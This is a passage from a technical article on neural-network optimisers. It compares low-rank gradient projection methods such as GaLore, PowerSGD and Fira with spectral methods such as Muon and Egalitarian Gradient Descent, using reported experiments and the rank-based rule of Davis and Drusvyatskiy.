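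The two findings are partly compatible, because some directions can stay stable while many others change from batch to batch. Some overlap also arises by chance. In the 60-million-parameter model, GaLore's usual subspace fills half of the available dimensions, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a lot. But the trends still differ, since Thomas found that the subspaces of Pythia-160M became somewhat less reproducible during training. The disagreement remains unresolved because the two studies used different models and measures of overlap.

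Thomas also reports that when GaLore trains Pythia-1B, the basis moves by 97% to nearly 100% of the maximum distance at each refresh. Random subspaces would be only 83% to 95% of the maximum apart at the ranks he used. His measurements probably compare individual singular vectors, which can rotate even when the subspace they span doesn't change.

A change of basis still matters for Adam because its running averages remain in the old coordinates. With standard settings, its average of squared gradients covers about 1,000 steps, while Thomas refreshed the basis every 160. Shortening the average to about 100 steps lowered the perplexity of Pythia-1B from 22.07 to 19.28. LDAdam, a 2025 method that converts the averages to the new coordinates and reuses the discarded part of the gradient, reached 18.73 with the 1,000-step average and 16.92 with the 100-step one. Ordinary Adam did worse with the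 shorter average, which suggests that the longer one hurts because of the basis refreshes.

GaLore works as well as it does because it keeps the few directions in which the gradient is strongest. At rank 128, it retained 67% to 73% of the squared gradient throughout Thomas's training of Pythia-1B, whereas a random subspace of that size would retain about 6%.

### Using the discarded part

Researchers had already met the problem of discarded gradients in distributed training, where many machines train one network and must exchange gradients at every step. They compressed the gradients to reduce communication. In *PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019), the machines send two thin matrices whose product approximates each gradient matrix. Each machine stores the part it didn't send and adds it to its next gradient, a technique called error feedback.

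Suppose that a gradient has constant singular values of 3 and 1 and that each message can carry only the strongest direction. The unsent part along the weaker direction accumulates from 1 to 2 to 3. At the fourth step it reaches 4, which exceeds the 3 along the other direction, so the message carries it instead. A fixed projection onto the originally stronger direction would never include the weaker one.

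With rank-2 messages, PowerSGD trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to 94.4% accuracy, compared with 94.3% for ordinary SGD, and sent 8 MB per pass over the data instead of 1,023 MB. A rank-2 random projection that was correct on average but had no error feedback reached only 75.9%. PowerSGD only approximates the directions, starting from those of the previous step, and *From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that it can fail to converge even with error feedback. Storing the error also takes one number per weight, which is acceptable when the aim is to reduce communication but cancels much of GaLore's memory saving.

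Later methods use the discarded part immediately instead of storing it. *Fira* (2024) keeps GaLore's projection and adds the remainder, G − PPᵀG, to each step. It keeps no running averages for the remainder, so it scales it to match the projected part. If Adam doubles the length of a column inside the subspace, Fira doubles that column of the remainder too. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Fira reached perplexities of 28.42, 22.37 and 17.35 at the three model sizes, compared with 31.50, 24.88 and 19.68 for GaLore. Discarding the remainder therefore raised perplexity by between 2.3 and 3.1 points. The two larger models did better with Fira than with full Adam.

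*Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla, 2025) measured how much of the gradient projection discards in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At rank 1,024, half of the model's width, the projected gradient was 70% to 80% as long as the full one. The squared lengths of the projected and discarded parts add up to the squared length of the full gradient, so a projected part 75% as long as the full gradient leaves out 44% of the squared length, more than the 20% to 30% that the paper describes as lost. At rank 256, the projected part was only 40% to 50% as long, so at least three quarters of the squared length was discarded.

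These shares are far below those Thomas measured at an even smaller rank. The models and training set-ups differed, and a subspace fitted to one batch keeps more of that batch's gradient than of the next batch's, but neither study establishes what caused the gap.

Rajabi and colleagues then rescaled the remainder as in Fira and converted Adam's averages at every refresh. With both corrections, the choice of subspace hardly mattered. After 10,000 steps at rank 512, the results for the one-billion-parameter model were:

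| Method | Choice of subspace | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, full rank | – | 4.10 |
| GaLore | Top singular vectors | 6.17 |
| GrassWalk, with both corrections | Small random moves | 3.86 |
| GrassJump, with both corrections | New random subspace at each refresh | 3.87 |

Keeping the subspace fixed gave a loss of 5.06, still better than GaLore with its refreshes. These runs were short, and a loss of 4.10 corresponds to a perplexity of about 60, so they are weak evidence about which method is best at the end of training. They do show that random directions can replace the leading singular vectors if the optimiser also uses the rest of the gradient.

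The remainder doesn't need an adaptive scale either. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Lean and Mean Adaptive Optimization via Subset-Norm and Subspace-Momentum with Convergence Guarantees*, apply momentum only inside a subspace and plain SGD outside it, and prove that this converges. They combined this with a single adaptive step size for each group of weights. On a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the combination matched Adam's final perplexity after 48,000 steps instead of 100,000 and used over 80% less memory for optimiser state. The shared step sizes alone took 58,000 steps, so most of the speed-up came from them rather than from the subspace.

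## Language-model gradients with many active directions, and the Muon optimiser

The experiments with GaLore suggest that the weaker directions of a language model's gradient matter in pretraining. Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, gives them far more weight than ordinary training does, because it makes all the directions in each step about the same size. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites evidence that Muon trains language models with about half the compute that AdamW (Adam with weight decay) needs. This evidence also suggests that the weak directions are useful, because otherwise most of each Muon step would be wasted.

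### Steps with equal singular values

A spectral update replaces the gradient G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … with

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

which has the same singular vectors but singular values of 1. For the earlier matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, this cuts the top direction's share of the squared size from half to 1%.

The equalised matrix gives the direction of steepest descent if we limit a step's largest singular value instead of the sum of its squared entries. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) gives a short proof. If no singular value of a step T exceeds 1, then no uᵢᵀTvᵢ exceeds 1 either, so the overlap between T and G is at most σ₁ + σ₂ + …. The equalised matrix reaches this maximum.

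Computing singular vectors at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with matrix multiplications:

1. Add the new gradient to a running sum of past gradients (momentum), giving a matrix M.
2. Divide M by the square root of its sum of squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1.
3. Replace M several times by a polynomial such as 3M − (16/5)MMᵀM + (6/5)(MMᵀ)²M.
4. Subtract the result, times the learning rate, from the weights.

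The polynomial changes the singular values but not the singular vectors. It roughly triples small values and leaves 1 unchanged. After five rounds, a singular value of 0.1 is within 1% of 1, but a value of 0.001 reaches only 0.24. The weakest directions therefore stay weaker than the rest. Muon's usual polynomial raises small values faster but leaves the results spread between about 0.5 and 1.5.

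### The rule for choosing between the two steps

Davis and Drusvyatskiy derived a condition for when a spectral step should lower the loss more than an ordinary one. Take one layer with incoming activations A for n examples, trained on squared error. If a step changes the weights by U, the new loss is exactly

L(W) + ⟨G, U⟩ + (1/2n)‖UA‖²,

where ⟨G, U⟩ adds up the products of matching entries and ‖·‖² adds up squared entries. The last term is the cost of curvature. We can bound it in two ways, with σ₁(·) for the largest singular value:

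- ‖UA‖² ≤ σ₁(A)² ‖U‖²
- ‖UA‖² ≤ ‖A‖² σ₁(U)²

Minimising the loss with the first bound gives an ordinary gradient step, and with the second a spectral step. If S is the sum of the singular values of G, the guaranteed decreases in the loss are

- n‖G‖² / (2σ₁(A)²) for the ordinary step,
- nS² / (2‖A‖²) for the spectral step.

The second divided by the first is (S²/‖G‖²) / (‖A‖²/σ₁(A)²), the nuclear rank of the gradient divided by the stable rank of the activations. The spectral step therefore has the better guarantee when the gradient's nuclear rank exceeds the activations' stable rank.

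A rank-one gradient has a nuclear rank of 1, so equalising can't improve the guarantee. In this case, multiplying the equalised matrix by S gives back G, as *Constant Step Sizes for Muon-Type Spectral Optimizers on Strongly Convex Quadratics* (2026) points out. Equalising also can't improve the guarantee if the activations are equally strong in all k directions, because their stable rank is then k and the gradient's nuclear rank can't exceed k.

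The step with the better guarantee isn't always the better step, but Davis and Drusvyatskiy also show that if the nuclear rank is at least twice the stable rank, the spectral step does at least as well as the ordinary step of the size used in the derivation. They extend the rule to each layer of a deep network, using an approximation that holds for small steps. They compare the spectral step with plain gradient descent, so their result doesn't directly explain why Muon beats AdamW.

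### A full-rank target with a concentrated first gradient

Their main model is a single layer that learns Y = W\*A, where W\* is a full-rank matrix. Starting from zero weights, the first gradient is

G = −W\*B, with B = AAᵀ/n.

When the activations come from ReLU units, B has one dominant direction because ReLU outputs are never negative. For standard normal inputs, a ReLU unit has an average output of 0.40 and a mean square of 0.5. The vector of averages therefore accounts for 0.16/0.5, or 32%, of the total squared size of the activations, however many units there are, so their stable rank is at most about π. With 1,000 units, the direction of the averages has a strength of at least 159 in B, while the other directions average about 0.34.

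The first gradient is concentrated because B is. If the activations were whitened, the same target would give a first gradient of −W\*, whose singular values are all equal if W\* is a rotation. So the low rank here comes from the activations, whereas in the linear networks and classifiers it comes from the target.

For example, suppose B has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, W\* is a rotation, and the learning rate for gradient descent is η = 1/200. After t steps the gradient is −W\*(I − ηB)ᵗB, so it has one singular value of 100 · 0.5ᵗ and 99 singular values of 0.995ᵗ.

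| Steps | Dominant direction | Each of the other 99 | Stable rank | Nuclear rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1.01 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 0.985 | 1.6 | 48 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.966 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.367 | 99 | 99 |

After three steps, the gradient has both a low stable rank and a high nuclear rank, like the matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Its largest singular value is nearly 13 times the next largest, but the other 99 add up to almost eight times the largest.

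By step 7, gradient descent has fitted the dominant direction, but the loss has only fallen from 99.5 to 46.1. The activations have a stable rank of 1.99, so under the rule, the guaranteed decrease in loss is about 50 times larger for a spectral step than for an ordinary gradient step. One spectral step would lower the loss by 23.3, and an ordinary step with a learning rate of 1/100 would lower it by 0.9. The actual decrease is only about 25 times larger, because the ordinary step does better than its guarantee. However, the spectral step moves the weights as far along the dominant direction, which was already fitted, as along the others, and this overshoot accounts for about half of the loss that remains after the step.

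Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove that this pattern holds for large layers with random W\*. If the number of units grows in proportion to the input dimension d, gradient descent takes about log d steps to fit the dominant direction. The nuclear rank then stays of order d for order d steps, which is a large part of the roughly d log d steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy. They prove similar results for several dominant directions and for labels that come from a different set of ReLU units. The full-rank target doesn't cause the early concentration, but the later spread depends on it, because the gradient's nuclear rank could never exceed r if W\* had rank r.

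### Measurements in NanoGPT

Davis and Drusvyatskiy then measured both sides of the rule while training a version of NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, with Muon.

| Weights | Stable rank of the activations | Nuclear rank of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward (MLP) matrices | Low throughout | Large throughout |
| Attention: query, key and output | Low throughout | Mostly large |
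| Attention: value | Low throughout | More modest |
| Token embedding | About 26 | Rises from about 100 to 400 |
| Output layer | Low throughout | About 43 over the last 1,000 steps |

The stable rank of the activations inside the MLP layers stayed far below its maximum of 3,072. The token embedding instead takes one-hot vectors as inputs, and their stable rank is exactly 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token. A value of 26 therefore means that this token makes up about 4% of the text. The rule predicts a smaller advantage for the embedding than for the hidden layers, and using Muon for the embedding changed the loss curves only slightly. This version of NanoGPT uses Muon for the matrices inside the transformer blocks and AdamW for the embedding and output layer.

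The measurements show that the condition holds where Muon works well, but not that the weak directions are why it works well. Goyal and Ramkumar (2026) tested this more directly in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, using a 12-layer NanoGPT model of width 768 trained on 800 million tokens. They set either the singular values above a threshold or those below it to 1, and left the others at their original sizes, which were all far below 1.

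| Directions set to equal size | Final loss |
|---|---|
| All (Muon) | 3.280 |
| All but the few strongest | 3.309 |
| Strongest 28%, on average | 3.425 |
| Strongest 1%, on average | 3.875 |
| None (momentum rescaled as a whole) | 3.591 |
| AdamW with warm-up, for comparison | 3.396 |

In the second row, the equalised directions held only about 13% of the squared size of the momentum. The few strongest directions held the rest but contributed almost nothing to the step, because their singular values stayed far below 1. Suppressing them raised the loss by only 0.03. Song and colleagues got a similar result when they removed the top Hessian subspace from each step, although that subspace covers the whole network and these directions belong to single matrices.

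The results for the strongest directions are harder to interpret because Goyal and Ramkumar used the same threshold for every matrix. A matrix with no singular value above the threshold practically stopped training, and at the higher thresholds this happened to most of the deeper layers.

They also tracked the gradient's effective rank, another count based on how evenly the singular values are spread. It stayed below about 280 for most of training, out of a possible 768. The effective rank rose under every optimiser when they lowered the learning rate over the last 600 steps, because the largest singular values shrank and the rest didn't. This fits the valley picture from the image classifiers, since smaller steps bounce less between the steep walls.

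In their CIFAR-10 experiments, too, training went worse when a few strong directions dominated the step. In a convolutional network, equalising only the large singular values matched Muon's accuracy of about 93.5%, and equalising only the small ones did about as well as SGD. This looks like the opposite of the language-model result, but the large singular values in this network were above 1, so setting them to 1 made them smaller.

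### Shortening delayed generalisation

Equalising can also help on tasks where a network fits its training data long before it does well on new examples, a delay known as grokking. In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2026) attribute the delay to gradient descent learning different directions at different speeds. Like Muon, their method, EGD, sets all the singular values to 1, but it uses the current gradient instead of momentum and computes the singular vectors directly.

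They illustrate the delay with a linear classifier that has one strong input feature and one weak feature of variance ε. The strong feature is enough to classify the training examples, but a large initial weight on the weak feature causes errors on test examples. Gradient descent shrinks this weight by a factor of about 1 − ηε per step. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.1, halving it takes 693 steps. If each step first divides the gradient by each feature's variance, the factor becomes 1 − η and halving takes seven steps.

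This calculation doesn't apply to EGD itself. The classifier's weights form a single vector, so its gradient has only one singular value, and equalising would change the gradient's length but not its direction. The evidence for EGD therefore comes from experiments:

| Task and optimiser | Test accuracy to reach | Without EGD | With EGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 97, SGD | 95% | 5,392 epochs | 116 epochs |
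| Parity of 4 hidden bits out of 50, SGD | 95% | 5,273 epochs | 254 epochs |
| MNIST, AdamW | 85% | 43,100 steps | 700 steps |
| Multiplication modulo 97, transformer with Adam | 95% | 55,780 steps | 1,170 steps |

The saving in time is smaller because computing singular vectors is slow. For addition modulo 97, the time fell from 157 to 11 seconds.

Part of the gain with SGD may come from longer steps. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob list one learning rate per task. In the addition network, the singular values of the first gradient were at most about 0.01, so raising them to 1 at the same learning rate makes the step at least about 100 times as long in every direction. Longer steps are unlikely to explain the results with Adam and AdamW, which largely cancel the overall scale of the gradient.

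EGD was unreliable in some settings. In the transformer, equalising all directions in the one treated layer made training extremely unstable. Keeping only the strongest directions, about 36 of them, made it stable and slightly faster. On the 4-bit parity task, a version that kept 30 directions reached 95% in 176 epochs, but one that kept 40 never did. The batches had 32 examples, which limits the gradient to rank 32, so at least eight of the 40 directions contained only rounding error. That may be why this version failed, although keeping 40 directions gave the fastest result on a 2-bit task with the same batch size.

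### Where equalising fails or amplifies noise

Davis and Drusvyatskiy trained a single 100-by-100 layer on fixed random features, first with ReLU and then with SwiGLU. Spectral descent was much faster than gradient descent with ReLU but much slower with SwiGLU. Each SwiGLU feature is the SiLU of one linear combination of the inputs multiplied by a second linear combination. The second factor is negative as often as it is positive, so the features average close to zero and have no dominant direction. Their stable rank therefore grows with the width and can exceed the gradient's nuclear rank.

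Muon still helps language models with gated activations, which are common. Davis and Drusvyatskiy cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues on a model with 160 million parameters. Switching all the attention and MLP matrices from Adam to Muon lowered the loss by about the same amount with an ordinary activation (0.36) as with a gated one (0.37). Switching only the second MLP matrix brought 62% of the full improvement with the ordinary activation and 27% with the gated one. This difference fits the rule, since that matrix receives the gated activations.

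Equalising can also amplify noise relative to the true gradient. Suppose the true gradient has strength 1 in one direction, and the choice of examples adds noise of strength 0.1 in each of 99 others. Noise then makes up about half of the gradient's squared size before equalising and 99% afterwards. *Delving into Muon and Beyond* (2026) argues that this is most harmful late in training, when the weak directions may be mostly noise, and that equalising can also make steps along informative strong directions too small.

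Momentum reduces the problem because it averages gradients before Muon equalises their singular values. For a rank-one signal with Gaussian noise, *Denoise First, Orthogonalize Later* (2026) proves that this order aligns the step better with the signal than equalising each gradient's singular values and then averaging. Averaging first keeps the signal's singular vectors from mixing with the noise.

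Xie (2026), in *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima*, makes a theoretical case for switching from Muon to SGD with momentum near a minimum, when Gaussian noise dominates the gradient. In Xie's model of this stage, Muon's average step is a rescaled gradient step, so SGD with momentum and a suitable learning rate makes the same average progress. Muon's equalising step also adds further random variation, which momentum reduces but never removes. In a quadratic approximation of the loss, this variation raises the level at which training settles, at every stable learning rate.

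Goyal and Ramkumar's language models don't seem to have reached it. Their final loss generally improved as they equalised more of the weak directions, even though the runs ended with a long reduction in the learning rate. But the runs lasted only 1,530 steps, so they don't test what happens much later in training. Thomas's measurements also suggest that the weak directions aren't pure noise.
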